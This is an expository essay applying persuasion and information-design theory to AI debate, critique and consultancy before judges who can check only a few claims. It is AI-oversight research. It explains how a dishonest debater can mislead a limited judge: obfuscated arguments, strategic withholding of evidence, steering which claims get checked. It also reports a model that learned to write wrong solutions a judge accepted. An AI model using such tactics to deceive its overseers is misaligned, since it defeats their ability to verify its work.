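# What information design theory predicts about adversarial debaters facing judges with limited verification budgets

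## Debate as a persuasion game before a judge who cannot check everything

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI models argue before a judge, who picks a winner. In critique, a closely related method, one model produces a piece of work and a second model argues that the work is wrong. In both methods, the judge knows less than the models and can check only a small part of what they claim.

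Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed having AI models debate. They looked at cases where one party knows more than another and has some choice over what the other sees, such as a seller facing a buyer or a prosecutor facing a court. They call the informed party the sender and the party who decides the receiver. In a debate, the debater is the sender and the judge is the receiver.

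### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human reads the exchange and names the winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. Neither is rewarded for informing the judge, but the hope is that doing so will turn out to be how a debater wins.

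Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what bears on the choice (the beaches, the Alaskan summer, Hawaii). Irving and colleagues argue that when both debaters are strong, this one line is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they might have had, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

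Debate can reduce a large question to one small enough for the judge to check. For example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too. Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names the false quarter, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge who can do only quick checks can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. The same judge reading a proof from one side can settle only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

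All of this depends on Bob being able to find the false half. Irving and colleagues state the assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" and treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. It can fail when arguments are obfuscated, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe as containing an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, so that a dishonest Alice can force at least a draw in older versions of debate. They also consider the experimental results up to 2025 mixed. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the gain had not carried over to set-ups with little or no information gap.

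More recent training often takes the form of critique. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model solve a mathematics problem as Alice and argue as Bob that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which they never updated, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share *r* of votes in her favour and Bob's was 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. When they trained Alice without Bob, she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they included Bob, the judge's verdicts remained reliable. Other researchers have tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three sets of experiments, with human and AI judges, that found lower accuracy under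 consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

A judge cannot check everything because some questions cover more material than a judge can look at. Irving and colleagues imagine asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory in cosmology, or which article about cats is the best on the internet. The answer itself may also run to a hundred pages. Human time is so expensive that they expected a trained predictor of human verdicts to judge most debates in place of people.

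### What the judge can afford

The verification budget, which limits the judge's checking, can take different forms that lead to different behaviour. The simplest is a cap on how many claims the judge can check before deciding. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, follow a 2004 model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which the receiver can inspect exactly one attribute of the thing at issue. They interpret this as a limit on time or understanding, since a shopper may be unable to learn about every technical specification of a phone. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that audit one another, with a budget *B* equal to the number of claims the auditor checks.

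The judge may instead face a price per check, so that it can check as much as it likes but pays each time. Ball and Gao trace this set-up to Robert Townsend's 1979 work on contracts. The judge then has to decide whether a check is worth its price. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge gives some claim a probability of 0.3. Without checking, the best verdict is "false", which is right 70% of the time. A check that settled the matter would raise this to 100%, so the judge should pay up to 0.3 for it. At a probability of 0.05, the same check is worth only 0.05, so a debater who makes the judge nearly certain also makes it less willing to pay for a check.

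When attention is limited, reading the debate uses up the judge's budget before any verification begins. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a receiver who privately bears the cost of processing the sender's messages. The sender cannot make the receiver read carefully, so must use messages both to persuade the receiver and to steer what the receiver attends to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) limited debaters to 100 words a turn to keep human judges paying attention. AI judges have a related weakness. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards wordy answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept Bob from making some points in the detail they needed.

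### Talk, evidence and commitment

How far a debater can sway the judge depends on whether it can lie and whether it can commit to a communication strategy in advance. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) varies these two features within a single game and recovers the three standard models of persuasion as special cases.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model of cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything and cannot make binding commitments. The sender can convey some information in equilibrium, but in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. That result requires the sender and receiver to have partly shared interests, but a debater with a side to defend has no such shared interest with the judge. Ball and Gao analyze the case where the verdict is yes or no and the sender wants a yes whatever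 the truth is. A lone debater whose claims nobody can check is in this position. If one message made a yes more likely than the others, the sender would always send it. So in equilibrium every message must lead to the same verdict, and the judge might as well not listen.

In the verifiable disclosure model, which goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who displays a chart of the projected lifetime cost of one furnace model. Even if the chart is accurate, a sensible buyer will wonder about the charts the salesman did not show.

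This suspicion can let the judge learn everything the debater knows without asking for it. Suppose an AI model has written a program and run ten tests on it, and the judge knows that a record of the results exists. The number of passes is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. The model can show the record or withhold it, and it benefits when the judge believes that more tests passed. If the model stayed silent whatever the result, the judge would guess the average, 5.5. But then a model with 6 or more passes would gain by showing its record. Silence would now mean between 1 and 5 passes, with an average of 3, so a model with 4 or 5 passes would show its record too. The average for silent models would then fall to 2, so a model with 3 passes would disclose, and then to 1.5, so a model with 2 passes would as well. Only a model with a single pass has nothing to gain from disclosure, so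 the judge correctly takes silence to mean the worst possible result. Economists call this process unraveling.

The argument depends on several conditions, and *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) collects the ones that economists have found most fragile. The judge must know that the evidence exists. In the example, if there is an even chance that the model never had the means to run the tests, the judge can't tell a silent model with 4 passes or fewer from one with no record, and estimates about 4.6 passes for either. The model must also give up nothing by disclosing, a condition that a tight word limit already breaks. Finally, the judge must be suspicious enough of silence. Fréchette and colleagues cite laboratory work in which receivers trusted silence too much, and senders responded by withholding more.

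Unraveling also requires that, in any group of senders who stay silent, at least one strictly gains by disclosing. This condition is the most likely to fail in a debate, because a debater who only needs approval gains nothing from looking better than necessary. Suppose the judge approves the program if the expected number of passes is at least 7. The model can announce "at least 4 passes" whenever that is true. The average of the numbers from 4 to 10 is exactly 7, so the judge approves. A model whose program has 9 passes could prove it, but the judge would approve the program anyway. In this equilibrium, 70% of programs are approved without any lies, compared with 40% under full disclosure.

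Disclosure models also assume that the judge can verify without effort whatever the sender presents. That is reasonable for an audited account but much less so for a forty-step argument. Evidence that the judge has no time to check works much like an unsupported claim. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by using images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal, and the debaters could not misreport them. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and to 74.4% if it did not.

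### The prosecutor's investigation

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender publicly commits to a signal before learning the truth. A signal is a rule that sets the probability of sending each message in each state of the world. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, place the model within a wider theory of how to choose what people get to know. The standard illustration comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2009 working paper published in 2011.

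A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the outcome in full. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one.

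The prosecutor's best investigation returns either "guilty" or "innocent". It always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of a hundred defendants, thirty are guilty and seventy are innocent, so the investigation returns "guilty" for all thirty guilty defendants and for thirty innocent ones. A judge who sees this result computes the posterior probability of guilt as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts sixty defendants in a hundred, knowing that only thirty are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

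The judge reasons correctly throughout, and when it puts the chance of guilt at one half, half of those defendants are guilty. But the investigation is worth nothing to the judge, because it does not increase the number of correct verdicts. Without it, the judge could acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, the judge correctly acquits 40 defendants and convicts 60, of whom 30 are guilty, so it is again right in 70.

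Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the best signal has this shape. When the judge acquits, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent, because clearing a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction. When the judge convicts, the judge is exactly indifferent between the two verdicts, because if the evidence were stronger than necessary, the prosecutor could get a few more innocent defendants convicted. If the test incriminates even slightly too many innocent defendants, the posterior probability of guilt falls below one half and the judge acquits everyone.

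Rationality puts only one constraint on what the prosecutor can do to the judge's beliefs. The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. This condition is called Bayes plausibility, and here it reads 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some signal produces any distribution of posteriors that meets the condition. The sender can therefore forget about subpoenas and laboratories and choose directly among distributions of belief. Write v̂(μ) for the sender's expected payoff when the judge's posterior is μ, τ(μ) for the probability of that posterior, and μ₀ for the prior. The most that the sender can get is

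$$V(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0 .$$

V is the concave envelope of v̂, the shape of a string stretched tight over the top of its graph. The prosecutor's graph is a step, at 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. The string runs straight from the origin to the top edge of the step, so V = 2μ up to 0.5, and is flat after that. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6, the conviction rate from before. The gap between the string and the graph at the prior is the sender's gain from persuasion. With a prior of 0.1, the prosecutor could convict 20% of defendants, and with a prior of 0.45, 90%. If the judge were worried enough about wrongful convictions to require a posterior of 0.9, the prosecutor could convict only a third of defendants at the original prior, and 90% of those convicted would be guilty.

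The same case comes out differently under the other two models. With cheap talk, the prosecutor would declare every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore the claim and convict no one. With verifiable disclosure, a prosecutor who has proof of guilt shows it, the judge treats silence as a sign of innocence, and the conviction rate is 30%, half the rate under commitment. Fréchette and colleagues point out that more power to commit makes a sender more informative if the sender can lie, but less informative if the sender can only withhold information. Their laboratory subjects moved in both predicted directions, although some senders who could commit behaved as if they could not.

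The prosecutor's ability to persuade therefore depends heavily on commitment. A prosecutor who could choose what to report after learning that the defendant was innocent would still report guilt, so the judge would have no reason to believe the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow rely on the law, or on a public test, to hold the sender to the signal. Whether training gives an AI model a comparable commitment is an empirical question. The example also leaves out the defence, which might commission its own test.

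### Who decides what the judge checks

Each of the three models fixes who decides what gets checked, usually implicitly, and none includes a verification budget for the judge to allocate. In cheap talk, there is nothing to check. In a disclosure game, the sender decides, because the judge verifies whatever the sender discloses. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender designs the test itself, and the judge only observes the result.

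A judge with a limited verification budget needs some way to choose which claims to check. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, the auditor draws them at random from a fixed list, and no interested party can influence the draw. In Ball and Gao's model, a buyer chooses what to inspect after hearing from the seller. The seller's message cannot change the buyer's mind by itself, for the same reason that cheap talk fails, but it can change what the buyer inspects. Suppose one of a product's three attributes is good. A buyer who inspects one at random finds the good one a third of the time. If the seller names two attributes, including the good one, and the buyer inspects one of those two at random, the chance rises to a half. The buyer understands the seller's strategy and may still do no better by inspecting the third attribute.

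The opponent can also choose what gets checked. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that Alice defends a claim that holds if a majority of the correct papers in a field support it, and that she says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts on her side. If Bob picks one of these at random to check, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one, however large the field is. Had Alice claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry could have tipped the majority, and Bob would have had to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat debate as a game in which a designer picks the rule that determines the winner, and the debaters then argue knowing that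 rule.

Who can check a claim matters even when nobody checks it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If she is lying, Bob can win immediately by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can infer that Alice told the truth and so learn the pixel's colour without seeing it.

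## One debater and a judge who can make one check

Without an opponent, a debate becomes consultancy. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best a judge can do here with a single check. In one example, a worker who has held two similar jobs applies for a third. The employer wants to hire the worker only if the average performance in the earlier jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. The worker knows how both jobs went and wants the new one regardless of how they went.

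### The judge's rule

In the model, two facts describe each case. The debater knows both, but the judge knows only how likely each combination is. The correct verdict is yes for some combinations and no for the rest. The judge wants to give the correct verdict, while the debater always wants a yes. The judge can check at most one fact, loses nothing by checking, and always gets an accurate result.

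Before the debater speaks, the judge fixes a persuasion rule, which Glazer and Rubinstein call a mechanism. The rule lists the messages the debater may send. For each message, it sets which fact the judge will check, and it may leave that choice to a lottery or call for no check. It also sets the verdict, based on the message and what the check found. The debater knows the rule and sends the message most likely to get a yes. The judge can punish a lie only by saying no, so a debater with a bad case has nothing to lose by presenting it as a good one.

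The error probability of a case is the chance that the judge gives the wrong verdict when the debater argues as well as the rule allows. The best rule minimises the average error probability, weighting each case by how likely it is and giving no weight to the debater's interests.

### The L-principle

Suppose an AI debater presents a two-step argument whose conclusion holds only if both steps are right, and claims that they are. If the judge checks one step, an argument whose other step is wrong gets through. If the judge rejects the argument without checking, a sound argument loses. Choosing among these responses at random spreads the error across different arguments without reducing the total.

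Glazer and Rubinstein turn this observation into a general result. Write (*i*, *j*) for the case in which the first fact has the value *i* and the second has the value *j*. Suppose that (*i*, *j*) deserves a yes, while (*i*, *s*) and (*t*, *j*), which each share one fact with it, deserve a no. On a grid, the three cases form an L with the deserving case at the corner. The L-principle states that under any persuasion rule, their error probabilities μ satisfy

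$$\mu_{ij}+\mu_{is}+\mu_{tj}\ \ge\ 1 .$$

To prove it, take the message that works best for a debater in case (*i*, *j*). Let *a*₀ be the probability that the judge says yes to this message without checking. Let *a*₁ be the probability that the judge checks the first fact and says yes on finding *i*, and *a*₂ the probability that the judge checks the second and says yes on finding *j*. The deserving case then gets a yes with probability *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *a*₂, so its error probability is 1 − *a*₀ − *a*₁ − *a*₂.

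A debater in case (*i*, *s*) can send the same message. The judge detects the lie only by checking the second fact, so this debater gets a yes with probability at least *a*₀ + *a*₁. Likewise, a debater in case (*t*, *j*) gets a yes with probability at least *a*₀ + *a*₂. A yes is an error in both cases, so the three error probabilities add up to at least 1 + *a*₀, which is at least 1.

The two-step argument contains exactly one L, so the judge does best by erring only in the least likely of its three cases. If each step is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, the sound argument has a probability of 81% and each of the half-sound ones has a probability of 9%, so the lowest possible error is 9%. The judge can reach it by always checking the first step and ignoring everything the model says. Listening to the model doesn't lower the error here because the argument deserves a yes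 in only one case, when both steps are right.

### Fixed rules and coin tosses

Listening to the debater starts to help the judge when a case can be good in more than one way. Suppose that each fact is a number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the correct verdict is yes when the two numbers add up to at least 1. A judge who ignores the debater can check the first number and say yes if it is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, for instance when the numbers are 0.6 and 0.1.

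The judge does better by letting the debater choose which number to check and requiring that number to be high. With a threshold of 2/3, the judge can make three kinds of error. Both numbers may be below 2/3 although their sum is large enough, as with 0.6 and 0.6. The first number may be at least 2/3 although the sum is too small, as with 0.7 and 0.1, and the same can happen with the second number. Each kind of error has a probability of 1/18, for a total of 1/6.

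The bar has to be this high because the debater always points to the better number. For a bar *z* of at least 1/2, the error is ½(2*z* − 1)² + (1 − *z*)², which is smallest at 2/3. At a bar of 1/2, the error is back to 1/4. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) attribute this to taking the debater's statement at face value, which means treating "I did better than half the population on this task" as equally good evidence no matter who picked the task.

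A third option is a random check. The judge asks for both numbers, tosses a coin to decide which one to check, and says yes if the claimed numbers add up to at least 1 and the checked number matches the claim. A debater with a deserving case tells the truth and always wins. A debater with 0.3 and 0.2 can tell the truth about one number, inflate the other, and win half the time. Half of all cases are undeserving and the judge wrongly accepts half of those, so the error is again 1/4.

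The L-principle implies that no rule can have an error probability below 1/6. If both numbers in a deserving case are at most 2/3, such as 0.6 and 0.6, lowering either one by 1/3 gives an undeserving case that shares the other number. The three cases form an L, so their error probabilities add up to at least 1. The deserving cases of this kind fill a triangle with an area of 1/18, and the undeserving cases paired with them fill two more triangles of the same size, so the total error across the three triangles is at least 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more sets of three triangles with the same minimum error, and none of the sets overlap, so the total error is at least 3/18, or 1/6.

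In other problems, the coin toss works better. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a suspect arrested on the testimony of two witnesses. The suspect's lawyer says that the testimonies contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect if they do, but can investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness may have told any of ten versions of events, and all hundred combinations are equally likely. Learning one witness's version doesn't change the probability that the other's differs, so a judge who ignored the lawyer would release everyone and be wrong in the 10% of cases where the testimonies agree.

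With a fair random check, the lawyer must report what each witness said, and the judge investigates one of the two testimonies, chosen with equal probability. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer must misreport one to claim a contradiction, and the judge catches this half the time. This lowers the error to 5%, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't choose at random. One such rule asks the lawyer to show a testimony that differs from version 1, which exposes agreement only when both witnesses told version 1.

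A lottery can also help when there are more than two facts. Take three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and let a case deserve a yes if at least two are true. The judge asks the debater to name two true facts, checks one of them at random, and says yes if it is true. The judge errs only in the three cases with exactly one true fact, wrongly saying yes half the time. That is 1.5 errors in eight cases, or 3/16. The best fixed rule says yes if the debater can show that the first or the second fact is true. It errs when only the first fact is true or only the second is, so its error rate is 2/8. A judge who ignored the debater and always checked the first fact would have the same error rate.

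Under a fixed rule, the debater's message only determines which fact the judge checks. The debater knows in advance which fact that will be, so anything it says about the other is cheap talk. When the judge tosses a coin, the debater has to make claims about both facts before knowing which one the judge will check, so the judge also gets usable information about the fact left unchecked. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) prove that random verdicts never help the listener in a model where the speaker chooses and presents the evidence.

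Even a fixed rule can do better by accepting only certain evidence. In an example from the same paper, a speaker claims that most of five independent facts support a position but can show only two of them. The error is 10/32 if the listener accepts any two supporting facts, but falls to 5/32 if the two must be adjacent in the list, because a speaker who has only two supporting facts often won't have an adjacent pair.

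Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested both arrangements in a laboratory. Senders learned two numbers from 1 to 9, made a claim about each, and wanted the receiver to accept regardless of the numbers. In one treatment the receiver chose which number to check, and in another the sender chose which to reveal. Receivers earned about the same in both treatments, and significantly more than when they had only the sender's word.

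Players did behave differently depending on who chose which number to reveal. When senders chose, they almost always revealed the higher number, and receivers mainly considered whether it was high enough. When receivers chose, they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and mainly considered whether the number matched the claim. A simple strategy was close to the best possible response to how senders actually behaved. The receiver checks the higher claim and accepts if the claims add up to a good case, the checked claim is true and the number is high enough.

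### Finding the best rule

For any problem with two facts and a finite number of cases, Glazer and Rubinstein reduce the search for the best rule to a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Let *p*ₓ be the probability of case *x* and κₓ its error probability. The programme is

$$\min_{\kappa\ge 0}\ \sum_x p_x\,\kappa_x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \kappa_{ij}+\kappa_{is}+\kappa_{tj}\ge 1\ \text{ for every L}.$$

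The L-principle guarantees that every persuasion rule satisfies these constraints, but some sets of error probabilities satisfy them all even though no rule produces them. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every solution to the programme is produced by some rule, by showing how to build that rule from the solution.

When the debater claims to be in the deserving case (*i*, *j*), the judge says no outright with probability κᵢⱼ. Otherwise the judge checks one of the two facts and says yes if it matches the claim. The probability of checking the first fact is at most the smallest κ among the undeserving cases that share the value *i*, and the same limit applies to the second fact and the value *j*. A debater in the undeserving case (*i*, *s*) who makes this claim gets a yes only if the judge checks the first fact, which happens with probability at most κᵢₛ. So a debater in an undeserving case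 never gets a yes with a higher probability than the programme assigns to that case. The construction also shows that the judge gains nothing by using the value it finds for anything more than testing whether it matches the claim.

The judge never needs any randomisation beyond a fair coin toss. Under at least one best rule, the judge responds to each claim to deserve a yes in one of four ways: say no, check one particular fact, toss a coin to choose which of the two facts to check, or toss a coin to choose between saying no and checking one particular fact. The proof uses a theorem from Alon (2008), *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics - II*. A linear programme always has a solution at a corner of the region that its constraints allow, and Alon showed that at every corner of this region, each error probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

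The two-witness example shows where the halves come from. Suppose there are only three versions of events, so the witnesses agree in three of the nine cases. Any two of these three cases form an L with a contradictory case at the corner. For the judge to release every suspect who deserves it, the error probabilities of any two cases of agreement must add up to at least 1. Setting all three to 1/2 satisfies this, for a total of 1.5. A fixed rule must set each one to 0 or 1, so its total is at least 2.

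Glazer and Rubinstein originally conjectured that the best rule would never need to reject a good case with probability 1/2, but Alon found a counterexample. In some problems, the best rule has the judge reject an honest debater with a good case half the time, because accepting more often would let through too many debaters who falsely claim to have one.

In any problem with two facts, the best rule has an error of at most 1/3. Let δ be the probability that a case deserves a yes. A judge who rejects everything has an error of δ. Under a fair random check, deserving cases always win and undeserving ones win at most half the time, so the error is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when δ is 1/3, where both equal 1/3. The bound is tight, because if each fact has three equally likely values and a case deserves a yes exactly when the two match, the judge can do no better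 than reject everything, which is wrong a third of the time.

The guarantee weakens as the number of facts grows. With *n* facts, a debater may need to lie about only one, and a random check then misses the lie with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. By the same argument, the judge's error rate is at most (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), which is 40% for three facts and 47% for ten. A judge who checks nothing can keep the error rate to at most 50% by always giving the verdict that is more likely at the start.

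Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a fixed rule is enough for two numbers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, provided two conditions hold. The first is monotonicity: raising either number never turns a deserving case into an undeserving one. The second is that the undeserving cases form a convex set, so any case on the straight line between two undeserving cases is also undeserving. Under the best rule, each number has a threshold, and the judge accepts if the debater can show one number that meets its threshold. The problem with the sum of two numbers meets both conditions. The problem with the two witnesses fails the first, because no version of events is better evidence of a contradiction than another.

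Convexity fails when a case needs both facts to be good enough, as with an argument that fails if any one of its steps fails. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with two values from 1 to 5, in which a case deserves a yes if both values are at least 2 and they are not both exactly 2. The cases (1, 5) and (5, 1) are undeserving, but (3, 3), halfway between them, deserves a yes. If the judge chooses which value to check at random, with equal odds, the rule makes 4.5 errors on average across the 25 possible cases, which is the minimum. Any rule that doesn't use randomness makes at least 5.

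Two rules can be equally good for the judge and very different for the debater. In another example with values from 1 to 5, the judge should accept a case when its two values sum to 6, 8 or 10, as they do in nine of the 25 cases. "Show me a 5" and a fair random check both produce eight errors on average. Under the first rule, the judge accepts nine cases and makes four errors in each direction. Under the second, the judge accepts 17 cases on average, and all the errors are wrongful acceptances. A judge who minds one kind of error more than the other can give it a higher weight in the linear programme, and the results still hold.

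### When the judge cannot commit

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the judge can follow the best rule without committing to it in advance, but without commitment the judge may also end up in other equilibria, including some that are better for the debater. Ball and Gao study such equilibria in a model where a seller steers what a buyer inspects. In a top-*k* equilibrium, the seller tells the buyer which *k* attributes of the product are best, but not how those *k* rank or whether they are good. The buyer checks one of the *k* at random and buys if it is good.

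In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. We can treat the buyer as a judge who approves if the expected number of good attributes meets some bar. If the debater says nothing, a judge who checks one attribute at random expects three good ones in total if it turns out good and one if it turns out bad, so the judge approves half of all products for any bar between 1 and 3.

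If the debater can now point to its single best attribute, the judge checks that attribute, finds it good unless all four are bad, and so approves 80% of products. This equilibrium holds only up to a bar of 5/3. Above that, the judge would rather check an attribute the debater did not recommend, since a product that passes such a check is likely to be good all round. But then the debater would want to recommend its worst attributes, and the message would lose its meaning. For higher bars, the debater can recommend two attributes, which wins approval 70% of the time and works up to a bar of 2, or three attributes, which wins 60% and works up to 7/3. Above 7/3, the debater gains nothing by talking.

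All the gains from talk may go to the debater. When the bar is exactly 5/3, talk raises the approval rate from 50% to 80%, but the judge is no better off than if it had ignored the debater and checked an attribute at random. Ball and Gao prove that the same is true at the highest bar at which each top-*k* equilibrium exists. *Essays in Microeconomic Theory* (Gao, 2019), which contains an earlier version of the work, adds that at these bars the debater would gain nothing more from being able to commit to a signal, as the prosecutor can in Bayesian persuasion.

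Ball and Gao also find a limit on how well a single check can separate good cases from slightly worse ones. A debater with *j* − 1 good attributes can copy the message of a debater with *j*. The judge will notice only by checking the one attribute that differs, and the chance of doing so is at most 1 in *j*, averaged over which attribute that is. The weaker case therefore wins approval at least (*j* − 1)/*j* times as often as the stronger one. For example, a forty-step argument with one bad step wins approval at least 97.5% as often as a flawless version. With ten checks, the same reasoning gives at least 75%. The limit follows from the debater's incentives alone, so a judge who can commit faces it too.

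### Many facts and graded verdicts

If the debater wants a high score rather than a yes, the judge can sometimes learn every fact from a single check, as Carroll and Egorov (2019) show in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*. In their leading example, a firm wants to know a programmer's skill at mathematics, *x*, and at coding, *y*, but has time for only one test. The programmer wants the firm to believe that *x* + *y* is as high as possible. The firm asks the programmer for the ratio *x*/(*x* + *y*), then gives the mathematics test with that probability and the coding test otherwise. It uses the ratio and the test result to work out the other skill.

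Suppose the candidate's skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. The honest ratio is 0.75, and the firm estimates a total of 0.8 whichever test it gives. If the candidate reports a ratio of 0.5 instead, the firm expects the two skills to be equal. It then estimates a total of 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test, and each test is equally likely. The average estimate is still 0.8, and the same holds for any other false ratio, so the candidate has no reason to lie.

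The method works for any number of facts that add up to a score. The judge asks the debater for all of them and checks one, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the claimed total. Suppose three facts are worth 5, 3 and 0 points, and the debater claims 5, 3 and 4. The judge checks the third with probability 4/12, catches the lie and gives a score of zero. Otherwise the debater gets 12, so its average score is 8, the same as for telling the truth. The judge doesn't need to know how likely the different cases are.

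Whether full learning is possible depends on how the facts combine into the score. Carroll and Egorov prove that it is possible when the score is submodular, which roughly means that each fact adds less when the others are already good. For example, if the score is the higher of two numbers, the judge can check whichever one the debater says is higher. They also prove that full learning is impossible when the score is strictly supermodular, so that each fact adds more when the others are good.

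If the score is the lower of the two, one check is not enough. A debater with a strong first fact and a weak second one gains so much from claiming that both are strong that only a certain check of the second will deter it. A debater with the opposite weakness makes the same claim, and only a certain check of the first will deter it. One check can't cover both facts. These two cases and the one where both facts are strong are the three that form an L. For the same reason, a single check can't reveal everything behind a yes-or-no verdict that requires both facts, or behind an argument that is only as strong as its weakest step.

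### Noisy checks

All these results assume that checks are never wrong. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, considers a judge who sees a noisy signal of the debater's quality, such as a worker's sales record. The judge no longer chooses what to look at, so the debater's message can only affect how the judge interprets the signal. Silva asks when the message helps a judge who can commit to a rule.

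The answer is never, if the signals are ordered, meaning that they can be ranked from worst to best so that a higher signal always favours every good type over every bad type. Sales records are an example. A firm might invite its workers to choose how it will judge them, but every good worker would want it to reward high sales, and so would every bad worker pretending to be good, so the firm would learn nothing by asking. Silva takes this as support for critics of self-appraisal at work, as long as ability has only one dimension.

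Talk becomes useful when good types differ from bad ones in different ways. Silva gives an example with two good types, worth 2 and 1 to the judge, and a bad type worth −1. The signal is either L or R. The better good type produces L three-quarters of the time, so the judge normally says yes after L. Suppose the weaker good type produces L less often than the bad type does. The judge can then offer a second option, with a slightly lower chance of a yes after L and a small chance of one after R. With the right probabilities, the weaker good type prefers this option and the bad type does not.

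A faulty test can have a similar effect. Suppose a buyer's test sometimes reports a product's true quality and otherwise reports one of the other levels at random. For some priors, the buyer's best rule is to ask the seller to name the quality and to buy only if the test reports exactly that level. A seller with a good product then names its true quality, because exaggerating makes a match less likely. A seller with a bad product names one of the good levels and hopes the test reports that level by mistake. The buyer must be willing to refuse even when the test reports a higher quality than the seller claimed.

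When checks are noisy, a judge using the many-fact method can't give a score of zero for any mismatch, because that would often punish honest debaters. Carroll and Egorov report that in one worked example, the version in which the firm asks only for a ratio still reveals the candidate's skills almost perfectly when the noise is small.

In Silva's most general case for listening, a worker has several skills, and the firm measures each with some noise. The firm can offer several evaluation tracks, such as one based only on technical results and another based only on social skills. Specialists choose the track that suits them, and the firm promotes more specialists without promoting more bad workers. The result assumes that one outstanding skill is enough to make a worker worth promoting, however weak the others are. An argument in which every step has to hold does not meet that condition.

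## Two debaters and room for only a few arguments

A second debater can help the judge even when a debate has room for only two arguments. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out how a judge should divide those two arguments between the debaters and which replies the judge should accept.

### Five facts and two arguments

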